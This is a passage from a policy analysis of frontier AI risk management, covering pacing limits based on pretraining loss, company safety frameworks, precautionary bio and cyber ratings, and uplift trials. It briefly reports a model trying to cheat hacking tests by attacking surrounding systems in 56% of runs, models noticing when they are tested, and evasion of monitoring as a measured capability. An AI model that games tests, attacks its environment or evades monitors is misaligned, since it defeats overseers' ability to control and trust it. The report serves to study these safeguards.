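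He also does not say who would decide whether a company had crossed a limit. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) point this out in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, although they support the proposal and want a reasonable third party to judge. OpenAI's leaders endorsed limits of this kind a week later in *People must remain in control of the future*. They want limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people, and want developers to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before passing each capability threshold. Downes (2026), in a short commentary of the same title, calls this a fancy way of saying there are no limits. That is too harsh on the principle, but a limit without a number does not yet constrain anyone.

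Larsen and colleagues list four difficulties that Pachocki himself names. Companies can't easily compare their scores. The score has little connection to tests that would guide a developer's decisions. It leaves out progress made after pretraining. And nobody knows how low the loss can go. A model that improves from 0.76 to 0.68 has covered half the remaining distance if the lowest possible loss is 0.60, but only about a sixth if it is 0.30.

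The comparison problem comes partly from the way companies divide text into tokens. Suppose two equally good models read the same piece of code, and the logarithms in the formula add up to 900 for each. If the first model divides the code into 1,000 tokens and the second into 1,250, their losses are 0.90 and 0.72. Davidmanheim says that Anthropic uses many more tokens per word than OpenAI, so a simple comparison would make Anthropic's models look much closer to any limit than they are. *The Weighted Perplexity Benchmark* corrects for this by dividing both totals by the same number of tokens. That requires both models to read the same text, but each company currently uses its own private code. Larsen and colleagues think a third party could easily put together a shared set.

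A company could also cheat by making a capable model look harmless. Larsen and colleagues imagine a very capable model that gives zero probability to any token containing the letter Z, so its loss on ordinary text is infinite. Auditors would notice this trick but might miss subtler ones, and it can be unclear whether an unusual training method is a trick.

The figures may be less precise than they look. According to *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026), OpenAI acknowledges that its set of test code is small. Mowshowitz also reports the philosopher Toby Ord's worry that the shape of OpenAI's curve comes from how the company measured it, though Mowshowitz doubts this.

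### Anthropic's reply

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December with his company's loss curve. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) calls loss an excellent research tool and says he is eager to work on shared measures, but he sees three drawbacks to basing a limit on loss.

First, the loss doesn't depend on reinforcement learning, which comes after pretraining. Kaplan compared losses with an internal Anthropic index of overall ability. According to *Epoch AI*, a set of notes on the subject, Anthropic adapted the index from a public one, and it combines hundreds of tests, most of them Anthropic's own, into a single score. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), a Japanese report on the reply, gives these figures for OpenAI's models.

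| Model | Loss | Anthropic's ability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | About 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | About 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | About 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | About 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4o and o3 have almost the same loss but differ by 22 points on the index. If developers had agreed never to go below a loss of 0.90, they would have had to give up GPT-4.5 but could have released o1 and o3, which were both more capable. Kaplan found the same pattern at his own company, where Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had almost the same loss but scored 130, 133 and 140.

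A limit on loss could also miss a lot of progress. Mowshowitz notes that the loss of OpenAI's models barely changed in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, except in the larger GPT-4.5. The models improved enormously in that time, mostly through later training and learning to reason before answering. A limit on loss would therefore have done little for most of that period, though it might do much more now that pretraining has begun to improve again, starting with GPT-5.3.

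The second drawback Kaplan names is that a company can change the number by adjusting how it trains or tests the model. The third is that a limit on pretraining would push companies toward more reinforcement learning, which he thinks "may be a more dangerous path". Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, cites another point from the same reply, that companies could spend the waiting time finding better training methods. Larsen and colleagues share this worry. If someone later lifted or broke the limit, a company could use all those methods at once and catch up very quickly.

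Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* gives some evidence on how much progress would continue under a limit on perplexity. It studied reasoning models whose weights anyone can download. Among those with the same perplexity, scores on Epoch's public ability index rose 52% as fast as they did at the frontier of such models (95% confidence interval 35% to 75%). If that held for the leading companies, a limit on perplexity could at most roughly halve the speed of progress, though Ivanov isn't sure it would hold. Under a real limit, companies would put more effort into everything the limit didn't cover, so the slowdown could be smaller.

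Slowing progress by half could still be well worthwhile, especially if developers used the time to improve monitoring. Larsen and colleagues see Kaplan's first objection as a reason to add other limits while keeping this one. Kaplan still wants to measure AI systems, and oaoage reports that he wants to combine measures of overall ability, the ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research. The Rupture Brief adds that he raises the idea of placing outside evaluators inside the companies.

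The last two of Kaplan's measures are closer to a threat model than perplexity is. Developers care whether a model can evade monitoring because they can already imagine it acting against their wishes while nobody is watching. Measuring evasion gives up some of perplexity's generality, but developers learn more about what to fix. If a model starts getting past their monitors, they know they need better monitors, whereas a fall in loss to 0.70 shows only that the model is better at predicting text.

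## The case for assuming that some threats have been missed

A developer that writes good threat models and tests for dangerous capabilities can still miss an attack if its list of attacks leaves that attack out and its list of capabilities to test leaves out the one the attack needs. People who hold the third view expect this to happen and want developers to pay for protection in advance.

Similarly, the budget for a bridge usually includes a contingency, which is money for problems nobody has identified. Builders don't have to name a problem before setting the money aside. But they can decide how much to set aside by looking at what went wrong on hundreds of earlier bridges, whereas AI developers have no such record.

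In the running example, the contingency is the chance the buyer assigns to an attack through an unlisted pathway. A buyer who omits it is in effect setting it to zero, and will never buy the general safeguard.

### The 2025 critique of company frameworks

In April 2025, Collman and colleagues accused the leading developers of leaving that line blank. Their essay appeared in a series from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies the dangers of superintelligent AI, though the series gives only its authors' views. Collman and colleagues read the frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI, which makes the Grok models.

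They judged each framework on whether it managed the threats people already understand, helped people understand more threats, and accounted for threats nobody yet understands. These tests correspond to the three tasks in their minefield comparison. Most frameworks attempted the first, and Anthropic and Google DeepMind also did some useful research towards the second. The paper found the third largely absent and cited the companies' own wording as evidence.

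| Framework | What the company wrote | The objection |
|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind, February 2025 | It derives thresholds from "the main foreseeable paths" to severe harm | An innocent-looking ability may do harm by a path nobody foresaw |
| OpenAI, December 2023 | It tests for the "worst known case" | Nobody may know the worst case |
| Meta, February 2025 | "It must be possible to identify a causal pathway" | Failing to find a pathway doesn't prove there isn't one |
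| Anthropic, March 2025 | It will make "a compelling case" that no threat model it leaves unevaluated carries substantial risk | Many small risks can add up to a large one |
| xAI, February 2025 (draft) | Safeguards are adequate "only if" Grok scores within set limits | Grok could score within the limits and the safeguards could still be inadequate |

Anthropic's wording was the most careful of the five, but it didn't account for small risks adding up. In the earlier case of twenty unlikely attacks, Anthropic could truthfully have said that none carried substantial risk, even though together they justified the general safeguard. The policy also left out highly persuasive AI because the company didn't yet understand the danger well enough. Collman and colleagues reply that a company can leave out a threat if it has shown the risk to be small, but not because it doesn't understand the threat.

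The best argument for assuming that some threats have been missed is that a model's abilities tend to improve together. A model that crosses one of a developer's thresholds has probably improved at other things too, and may have become dangerous in a way that nobody thought to set a threshold for. The safeguard that the developer then adds against the listed danger may do nothing about the unlisted one. If this is right, a developer should also worry more about unlisted dangers when a model crosses one of its thresholds.

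They also object that companies treat test results as a ceiling on what a model can do, when the results show only a minimum. Google DeepMind wrote about models that "pose risks of severe harm", where the critics would have written "we assess to pose".

The critics overreach when they write that covering 99% of the possible lines of attack can mean successful defence only 1% of the time, as happens in cybersecurity. This is true if nearly every attacker finds the remaining gap, but a terrorist who gets one or two attempts may never find it.

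### A number for the unknown

Collman and colleagues want each developer to publish the total risk it expects to create, the reliability of its safeguards, the rate at which its tests miss dangers or raise false alarms, and the residual risk it is willing to accept. They also want it to explain how it arrived at each figure. The estimate of total risk has to include the risk from causes nobody has thought of. Collman and colleagues would accept an estimate as rough as a 5% chance of catastrophe through unanticipated pathways, because a 20% chance has very different practical implications from 2% or 0.2%.

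In the running example, the general safeguard costs $5 billion. If the chance of an unlisted attack is 20%, the safeguard saves $60 billion on average. At 0.2%, it saves only $0.6 billion. A guess that is wrong by a factor of three would not change the decision in either case. At 2%, however, the safeguard saves $6 billion, so a slightly lower guess would reverse the decision.

If companies published their numbers, outsiders might just say they were wrong. The critics answer that this is largely the purpose of publishing them, since nobody can correct a number that a company keeps to itself. A bigger problem is that a company could publish an estimate of 1% to avoid spending $5 billion. Collman and colleagues know that companies have reasons to play down their risks, and want the estimates made public, or at least shown to auditors and regulators who can recognise a bad one and halt dangerous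 work. Whether anyone can estimate the figure well enough is a separate dispute.

### What had changed by late 2026

Anthropic no longer promises to argue that none of the threat models it has left unevaluated carries substantial risk. It rewrote its policy in February 2026, and the promise does not appear in *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect in July. The policy instead requires Anthropic to publish a Risk Report every three to six months. Each report must explain how Anthropic chose which threats to assess, how much risk each still poses after safeguards, how large the overall risk is, and why the benefits justify it.

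An overall assessment is closer to what the critics wanted than the old promise was, because Anthropic can't exclude twenty small risks from it one at a time. But Anthropic doesn't have to include threats it hasn't listed. It doesn't have to give a number either, although it says on its page of policy updates that the reports "quantify risk" (Anthropic, 2026). Persuasion is still not among the policy's four capability thresholds.

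Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, comes closest to the old promise. One of the eight claims in its argument about misalignment is "Threat modeling is sufficient". Another is that severe, pervasive misalignment is very unlikely to have gone undetected in Anthropic's models. This second claim tries to address something unknown, but within a category of threat that was already on the list. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, the company now rates the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment in high-stakes settings as "low", up from "very low" in February. Readers can't tell from "low" alone whether the risk is above or below 1.7%.

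Events in 2026 gave the critics some support. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, reviewed part of Anthropic's February report. Its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* found that Anthropic had considered the danger of fully automated AI research but had missed the possibility that AI would greatly speed up research before then. So the list had a gap, though one outside review was enough to find it. Targeted safeguards can also fail because they are not running. The Next Web reports that the filters Anthropic uses to block help with biological weapons did not run on some contractors' conversations for eleven months.

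Listed abilities are also getting harder to detect. Anthropic said in August that it was less confident in its assessment of an unreleased model than in its earlier assessments. According to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026), the company's most concrete tests no longer detected improvements in its models' abilities.

In the same month that the critics' essay appeared, OpenAI replaced the framework they had quoted. *Updating our Preparedness Framework* says that an internal group "assesses residual risk" and advises the company's leaders, so OpenAI at least uses the concept the critics asked for. But the critics' objection to Meta's causal-pathway clause now also applies to OpenAI's plausibility criterion.

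OpenAI has done more about another complaint, that frameworks set standards for releasing a model but not for training it. In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026), OpenAI says developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. It calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star", so they are still some way from being required. In November, OpenAI announced in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* that four outside organisations, including METR, would examine its models' alignment, safeguards and monitoring from inside the company. Anthropic has begun working with embedded evaluators too. This partly meets the demand for auditors. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a commentary from the AI governance research group GovAI, finds Anthropic's Risk Reports valuable for transparency but still largely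 reliant on the company's own account.

### Restraint

People who agree that developers have missed some threats can still disagree about what to do. One option is restraint, which delays the arrival of dangerous abilities.

The mildest form of restraint is a wider safety margin. In the earlier testing example, the developer wanted its protections in place by the time a model scored 70. It could set the threshold at 60 instead, in case an unlisted attack needs less skill than the listed one. With scores rising ten points every three months, the developer would need its protections ready three months sooner.

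Engineers used to build this way. Collman and colleagues point out that older pressure vessels often had thicker walls because nobody could yet calculate the loads precisely. They admit that such designs could still fail in unexpected ways. Some vessels broke because the metal turned brittle, which thicker walls don't prevent.

A developer can also slow down. Amodei defends this but rejects a halt, which he considers infeasible and undesirable. He doesn't want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first, and he expects great benefits from it. Besides delaying its next model, Anthropic has paused the general release of new advanced models so that its safety measures can keep up, as Eadicicco (2026) reports in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. It also plans to publish a policy framework on the pace of AI development by 15 January 2027, according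 to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026).

Anthropic has promised less than it has done. Its policy requires it to delay a highly capable model in two situations. The first is when it has a clear lead over every competitor and can't yet make a strong case that it has contained the risk. The second is when all its competitors with comparable models can make that case and Anthropic's protections fall short of theirs. Otherwise Anthropic says only that it would "strongly consider pausing". *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, an essay about the rewrite whose author was involved in the original idea, says that a substantial voluntary pause was never a core goal of such policies.

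Collman and colleagues go further and want developers to halt any approach whose estimated risk exceeds its expected benefits. They think an honest estimate would show that today's approach fails this test, because building superintelligence with our present understanding would most likely end in disaster. They don't expect engineers to find adequate safeguards against a superintelligent system with the wrong goals, so no amount of extra protection would satisfy them.

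Restraint is the only safeguard that works against every possible attack, because nobody can misuse a model that doesn't exist. But the developer gives up everything good the model would have done, and a rival may build it anyway. A delay may also just postpone the danger, unless somebody uses the time to reduce it.

### General protection

The other remedy is to assume that dangerous abilities will arrive and try to make the harm smaller, slower or easier to undo. A company can do this by putting several safeguards in an attacker's way. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* describes one for each stage of a model's life: isolated computing environments during research, close monitoring when its own staff use the model, and protections against misuse after release. OpenAI learned from the Hugging Face breach that isolation alone could not contain its most capable models, as EconoTimes' *OpenAI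 tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026) reports.

Anthropic is aiming for what it calls an "eyes on everything" state. It plans to keep records of all critical work on its models and use AI to search those records for security threats, suspicious behaviour by people or AI systems, and training that departs from its published principles. This search might pick up an attack that nobody has described, if the attack leaves something odd in the records.

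Companies can also make their decisions easier to reverse. For example, a developer that runs a model only on its own computers can withdraw it after discovering a danger, which it can't do once it has published the weights.

The combined effect of several layers depends on whether they fail for the same reasons. Suppose a buyer adds a second general safeguard that also removes 30% of whatever loss reaches it. The two remove 51% between them if they fail independently, but the second adds nothing if both fail against exactly the same attacks. The legal scholar Noam Kolt therefore recommends that regulators build a portfolio of diverse, uncorrelated strategies and keep trying new ones. He calls this "algorithmic preparedness" and draws on public health, financial regulation and climate policy.

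Much of the protection lies outside AI companies, in hospitals, banks, software suppliers and governments. *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies* (Mengesha, 2026) argues that developers' policies concentrate on preventing harm and neglect what happens when prevention fails. The companies, cloud providers and public agencies involved might then have their first serious discussion during a crisis. Health authorities and nuclear regulators have tried to avoid this. International health rules oblige countries to report certain outbreaks within a fixed time, and nuclear regulators share a scale for classifying accidents, so they don't have to argue about terms during an emergency.

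Mengesha proposes a public registry to do something similar for AI. An authority would describe a range of crises, and companies and agencies would file plans setting out what would make them act, what they would do and what resources they had set aside. They might also post a bond that they would lose if they failed to act. A plan that settles who calls whom, and who can cut off access to a model, would be useful even in many crises the authority hadn't thought to describe.

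Mengesha wants this in addition to prevention, which he still considers the better investment against existential risks. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue for strengthening society rather than restricting models. They doubt that anyone can keep powerful AI in a few hands for long, and they think that trying would leave society dependent on a few companies. They also point out that a request for a persuasive email often doesn't show whether the email is for marketing or for fraud, while an email provider can see where the message came from and how many people received it. In *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (2024), Jamie Bernardi and colleagues add that restrictions on developers become harder to maintain as training gets cheaper and more people can build a model with a given ability.

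This is persuasive for harms that come in many small instances, such as fraud, because society can learn from the early cases. It is much less persuasive for a disaster from which nobody could recover. Protection against such a disaster has to work the first time, so restraint is more attractive.

### A military precedent

Military planners have faced a similar choice. In the 1990s the United States sized its forces mainly to fight two regional wars at about the same time, usually imagined as being against Iraq and North Korea. In 2001 the Pentagon said it would focus more on how an enemy might fight than on who the enemy was or where the war would happen. Paul Davis of the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, worked out the method in *Analytic Architecture for Capabilities-Based Planning* (2002).

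Capabilities-based planning means preparing for what an adversary could do in a wide range of circumstances, instead of for one named war. For example, an air force can protect an airfield from missiles by strengthening its shelters and spreading out its aircraft, without knowing which of many possible enemies might attack. Similarly, an AI developer can secure its model weights without knowing who might try to steal them.

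Critics complain that the method sets no limit on spending. A general who plans for two particular wars can say how many tanks would be enough, but a general who has to prepare for anything an enemy might do can always find something else to buy. Davis's definition partly answers this complaint, because it requires planners to work within an economic framework that forces them to compare options and choose between them. But somebody still has to decide how large the budget should be.

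In the running example, the limit comes from the probability of an unlisted attack. Suppose the buyer can keep adding general safeguards, each of which costs $5 billion, fails independently of the others and removes 30% of the loss that remains. Each one saves less than the one before, so at some point the next isn't worth its price. Counting only unlisted attacks, with a loss of $1,000 billion, the buyer should stop here:

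| Chance of an unlisted attack | Safeguards worth buying | Total cost |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2% | None | $0 |
| 2% | 1 | $5 billion |
| 5% | 4 | $20 billion |
| 20% | 7 | $35 billion |

If the safeguards tend to fail against the same attacks, the buyer should stop sooner. A buyer who says only that the chance is above zero can't use the table and has no basis for deciding how many safeguards to buy.

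## Does measured capability track danger?

A developer could use a model's test scores to judge which row of that table applies. But if scores are a poor guide to danger, the developer may pay for protection it doesn't need, or go without protection it does need because the model did badly on a test of the wrong capabilities.

In 2025 two companies had to decide with tests that gave no clear answer. Both decisions concerned biological weapons.

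### Anthropic and OpenAI decide in doubt

In May 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) protections because it could not rule out that the model needed them (Anthropic, *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections*, 2025). Its policy at the time required these protections for models that could significantly help people with a basic scientific education to obtain, make or use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The policy also required them for any model that Anthropic hadn't yet shown to be well below that threshold.

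The most direct evidence came from a trial in which groups of 8 to 10 people spent up to two days writing a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. People with only the internet scored 25% on average. Those who also had Claude Opus 4, with its safeguards removed, scored 63%, or 2.53 times as much. Anthropic had judged that a ratio of up to 2.8 would keep the risk acceptable and that 5 or more would add significant risk, so the model was just within the acceptable range. Each average had a margin of 13 points. If both were off by that much in opposite directions, the ratio could be as low as 1.3 or as high as 6.3.

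The other tests gave mixed results. The model scored 0.83 on one long virology task, above the 0.80 that Anthropic treated as a sign of dangerous ability, and 0.72 on another. But it beat experts on only 17 of 33 questions about biological weapons, compared with 18 for its predecessor and a level of concern of 27. Outside specialists found that it still made mistakes that would have stopped many attackers.

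Anthropic's main new safeguard was a set of AI classifiers that read questions and answers in real time and block a narrow range of information about biological weapons. It also paid outsiders to report ways around the classifiers, and protected the model's weights with more than 100 security controls. One control limits how fast data can leave the computers that hold the weights, which are a very large file, so a thief would need a long time to copy them and someone might notice. Anthropic expected the classifiers to add "only moderate compute overhead" and to block some legitimate questions by mistake. It said it might remove the protections if further testing cleared the model. Nine months later it was still using and improving them, and described the cost to the company as reasonable.

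In July 2025, OpenAI released ChatGPT Agent, which could search the web and carry out tasks there. OpenAI rates a model "High" in biology if it could meaningfully help a novice to cause severe biological harm. It gave the agent this rating without definitive evidence that it met that threshold. Earlier models had been close, and several seemingly minor improvements could together have pushed this one over. Fortune (2025) quotes an OpenAI employee as saying it would have been "deeply irresponsible" to release the model without the protections that came with the rating.

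The evidence was mixed here too. The agent did no better than earlier models on questions about fixing failed virology experiments. It correctly answered four of ten very hard questions that depended on searching the scientific literature, while the earlier o3 model averaged 1.5. Seven experts who spent a few hours with the agent thought it could save trained researchers days of work. They also found wrong details that could delay a semi-experienced attacker by months.

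OpenAI trained the agent to refuse dangerous requests and added two layers of monitoring. A fast classifier picks out conversations about biology, and a slower reasoning model then checks whether an answer would help someone make a weapon. On deliberately difficult examples, the second monitor caught 84% of the dangerous material, but about 35% of what it flagged was harmless, which burdens biologists with legitimate questions.

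OpenAI also gave people without a background in biology one-hour quizzes on making two dangerous agents. Average scores for the first agent were 45% without ChatGPT Agent and 51% with it. For the second, they were 38% without it and 37% with it. This is mildly reassuring about the product, but the participants used a version with safeguards, so the result can't show whether the model would have been harmless without them. When GPT-5 came out the following month, OpenAI gave its reasoning version the same precautionary rating, still without definitive evidence.

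Both decisions look sensible on the figures in the running example, where the targeted safeguard breaks even at about 0.13% and the general safeguard at 1.7%. Suppose there is a one-in-four chance that a model has crossed the threshold, and that crossing it adds one percentage point to the chance of an attack. The expected increase is then 0.25 percentage points, about twice the targeted safeguard's break-even point but far below the general safeguard's. Quite weak evidence can therefore justify a cheap targeted safeguard, but not the general one.

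### Novices in the laboratory

Controlled trials should be better evidence than quizzes. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest such trial in a physical laboratory, which ran for eight weeks in the summer of 2025. The researchers randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience to use either the internet alone or the internet plus the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with safety classifiers switched off. Participants attempted five tasks that together resemble the process of making a virus from its genetic sequence. They had a fully equipped laboratory but no instructions, and had to work out which materials to use.

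Of the 77 people with AI, 4 (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, compared with 5 of the 76 without it (6.6%). The ratio of these completion rates is 0.79 (95% confidence interval 0.24 to 2.62), so the trial is compatible with AI being a serious hindrance or a considerable help. The researchers had planned for success rates of about 40% with AI and 19% without. Because so few people succeeded, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds.

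The less demanding measures suggest a modest benefit. The AI group did better at growing cells (69% succeeded, against 55%) and was ahead at 21 of the 22 steps tracked. The researchers pooled the tasks in a statistical model and estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.42 times as likely (95% credible interval 0.74 to 2.62). Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model.

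Novices gained far more on problems they could solve at a computer. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave eight sets of biology problems to 57 novices. Some had up to 13 hours for a problem. The novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those without. They also beat experts on three of the four sets that allowed a comparison, though the experts had only 15 to 30 minutes per question.

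| Study | Participants | Task | Effect of AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Claude Opus 4 | Groups of 8 to 10 | Write a plan for acquiring a weapon | Score 2.53 times as high |
| OpenAI, ChatGPT Agent | 33 to 48 per condition | Answer a quiz, safeguards on | No large effect |
| Hong and colleagues | 153 | Complete three core laboratory tasks | 0.79 times as likely (0.24 to 2.62) |
| Zhang and colleagues | 57 | Solve biology problems at a computer | 4.16 times as accurate (2.63 to 6.87) |

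The review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) concludes from the last two studies that AI may help much more with digital analysis than with physical laboratory work. Most tests of AI models are digital, so their scores may not be a reliable measure of danger.

In the running example, each of ten groups had a 10% chance of building the weapon once it had the necessary knowledge, with or without AI. Suppose AI also multiplied this chance by 1.42, the improvement Hong and colleagues estimate for a typical task. The chance of the listed attack would rise from 0.5% to 0.71%. At the ends of their interval, it would be 0.37% or 1.3%. At any of these figures, the targeted safeguard is worth buying, and the general safeguard is not worth buying against this attack alone. So even a trial as inconclusive as this one can be precise enough for a decision, if it tests the right step and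 the other figures are roughly correct.

But the models in that trial are well over a year old. The same review describes evidence that newer ones can accurately guide a user through recovering live poliovirus from synthetic DNA. Tests of new models are often much less thorough than the 2025 trial. In the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), published in November, the developer Reflection describes a small trial comparing how well its Beam model and a rival, Kimi K3, helped novices plan the reconstruction of a virus. The trial involved no laboratory work, and its result was not statistically significant. One of the researchers behind the 2025 trial, writing for METR (2026), notes that in-depth studies often don't fit into commercial release cycles.

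### Hacking

Testers can measure hacking ability much more directly by asking a model to break into a real web browser on a computer they own. If the model succeeds, it has found a flaw that a criminal could use on other people's computers the same day.

OpenAI gives a model its highest cybersecurity rating, "Critical", if the model can find unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems and write working attacks on them without human help. A model also qualifies if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-protected targets when given only a general goal. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out this level for its coming model Astra. It paused internal work with Astra that didn't yet meet stricter security requirements and continued testing.

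Astra got a perfect score on a test of turning known flaws into attacks. OpenAI thought the model might have seen some of the answers in training, so it built a new version of the test from 20 serious flaws disclosed more recently. Astra again did much better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and used two previously unknown flaws. In separate tests led by experts, Astra broke out of a hardened browser and ran commands on the underlying computer. On 1 September, after 25 days, OpenAI concluded that Astra was Critical. Anthropic, by contrast, was still in doubt about biology nine months after activating ASL-3.

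The protections were more burdensome this time. OpenAI delayed parts of Astra's development and release by several weeks and at first gave only a small group of testers access to its advanced hacking abilities. It trained the model to refuse more attempts to get forbidden help with hacking (91.5% in its tests, up from 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol) and added monitors that can stop a task. OpenAI warned that the monitors would sometimes interrupt legitimate work, including work unrelated to security.

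An early outside assessment, Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, found that the model could pose a meaningful risk to real systems but reported no successful attacks on fully hardened targets. In December the UK's AI Security Institute published a harder test, for which it had built a simulated company network called Zero Energy. Security specialists had reviewed the network, and nobody had deliberately left a way in (AI Security Institute, *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra*, 2026). GPT-6 Astra broke in (Kovacs, *UK's Hardest AI Hacking Test Doesn't Survive Its First Round*, 2026). Its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, did so in all 12 attempts. The fastest took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost about $50 in computing.

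The institute switched off the models' safeguards for the test, so an ordinary customer would have found it harder to get the same result. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) adds that no security team was watching the network and that a mistake in the setup gave the model a head start. A real company might have noticed the intruder and shut it out. Still, the test gave no reason for a buyer who had doubled their estimate of the hacking risk in September, because of OpenAI's tests, to halve it again in December. Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026) reports that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre responded by telling organisations to reassess their resilience now.

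The case for adopting safeguards based on capability alone is strongest for hacking, because many kinds of attacker could use the ability to break into a well-built network.

### How scores mislead

Test results are only a lower bound on what a model can do, as Collman and colleagues pointed out, and OpenAI describes its own results that way. In the computer study, for example, the AI models often scored higher alone than novices did with their help. In the laboratory trial, 40% of the people with AI never showed it a picture of their work. A more practised user might have got further, and Hong and colleagues warn against reading their result as a worst case. Irregular's finding about hardened targets poorly predicted what GPT-6 Astra could do against the institute's network, although the targets were different.

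Tests also become less informative as models improve. Expert virologists average about 22% on the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of difficult questions about laboratory problems. Claude Sonnet 3.7 had already beaten that score, so Anthropic could learn little from the newer Claude Opus 4's pass. According to *Section 2*, a summary of Anthropic's later tests, Claude Mythos Preview scored 57%. The same is happening with tests in which a model has to carry out a task, not just answer questions. *ABC-Bench* (2026) introduces one for biology and reports that leading models already match or exceed experts on it.

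A test that barely distinguishes dangerous models from harmless ones can change a decision even when the danger stays the same. The developer in the earlier example thinks there is a 20% chance that its next model has a dangerous skill, and a 5% chance of an attack if it does. Suppose the test flags 95% of models with the skill and 40% of models without it. A flagged model then has about a 37% chance of having the skill, which makes the chance of an attack about 1.9%, just enough to justify the general safeguard. A model that isn't flagged has only a 2% chance of having the skill, so the safeguard isn't justified. Now suppose models improve at everything the test covers, so that it also flags 90% of models without the skill. A flag then raises the chance that the model has the skill only from 20% to 21%. The chance of an attack is about 1%, and the general safeguard is no longer justified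 even for a flagged model.

Developers can fall back on comparing a new model with the previous one, but Anthropic warns of a "frog-boiling effect", in which a series of small improvements hides the crossing of an important threshold. OpenAI tried to avoid this in its reasoning about ChatGPT Agent.

Scores can also exaggerate danger, because an attacker needs more than ability. The laboratory trial provided equipment and materials that a terrorist would have to obtain without attracting attention, and its participants didn't have to combine the tasks into one complete process. Most people who could do all this don't want to. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, forecasters associated a future trial finding that AI made novices five times as successful with only a doubling in the likelihood of an outbreak caused by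 people. If they are right, a developer who assumed that danger rises in proportion to ability would overestimate the resulting likelihood by a factor of two and a half.

When the possible attacker is the AI itself, a more capable model can even be less dangerous. After the Hugging Face breach, OpenAI gave its models very hard hacking tasks in a simulated environment, with tempting chances to cheat by attacking the systems around them. GPT-5.6 Sol, without its usual safeguards, tried to cheat this way in 56% of the tests. Astra was a much better hacker but never tried. OpenAI had trained Astra to respect restrictions, which may have reduced the danger more than its extra skill increased it. However, models are also getting better at noticing when they are being tested, which makes this result less reassuring.

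Shortly after the ASL-3 decision, Ho and Berg, writing for the research group Epoch AI, asked whether the developers' tests measure the real risk that amateurs will make biological weapons. Later evidence suggests that they measure part of it. The tests are a fairly good guide to whether a model can supply knowledge, a much weaker guide to whether a novice can use that knowledge at a laboratory bench, and almost no guide to who will try. Specialists also designed these tests with a particular danger in mind. For a skill that nobody has connected with an attack, a developer would have a score but would not know which other obstacles an attacker still faced.

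### The incentive not to declare

By February 2026, after more than two years of working with capability thresholds, Anthropic had found them "far more ambiguous than we anticipated". Its models passed most of the quick and easy tests in biology, so it could no longer argue convincingly that the risk was low, but passing those tests wasn't strong evidence that the risk was high. An extensive laboratory trial that Anthropic supported also gave ambiguous results. Such studies also take so long that more powerful models are available by the time they finish.

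This undermined one purpose of the thresholds. Anthropic had hoped that evidence of a model crossing one would help persuade other companies and governments to act too. A company that isn't sure its own model is dangerous has trouble persuading a rival to spend money on the problem.

Uncertainty also leaves room for self-interest, because the company that runs the tests usually interprets the results and pays for any safeguards that follow. Suppose a developer would bear only a tenth of the $1,000 billion loss from an attack, and the public the rest. The general safeguard would then break even for the developer at a probability of about 17%, compared with 1.7% for society. If the evidence suggests a probability of 5%, the developer can save $5 billion by concluding that its model falls just short of the threshold. It can do this without lying, by giving more weight to the reassuring tests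 or ordering another study.

None of the three decisions described here went that way. Anthropic and OpenAI both chose the stricter rating for biology, though they could have argued for the looser one, but the protections were a fairly small burden. OpenAI's rating of Astra is better evidence of good faith because it came with weeks of delay. Even so, OpenAI's incentives were mixed, since customers also learn from a "Critical" rating how powerful a model is.

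The temptation to shade a test result grows as the required safeguards become more demanding. Anthropic said that the safeguards its old policy required at higher levels might be impossible for one company to put in place alone. It cited a RAND report that described security against the most capable state hackers as "currently not possible". A company bound by such a policy would have to stop work or break its promise as soon as it admitted that a model had reached the higher level. Anthropic considered defining those levels to make compliance easy, but decided that this would undermine the policy's purpose. Instead, it rewrote its commitments before any model reached that point. The company now has less reason to shade a test result, but it is also committed to doing less in response to one.

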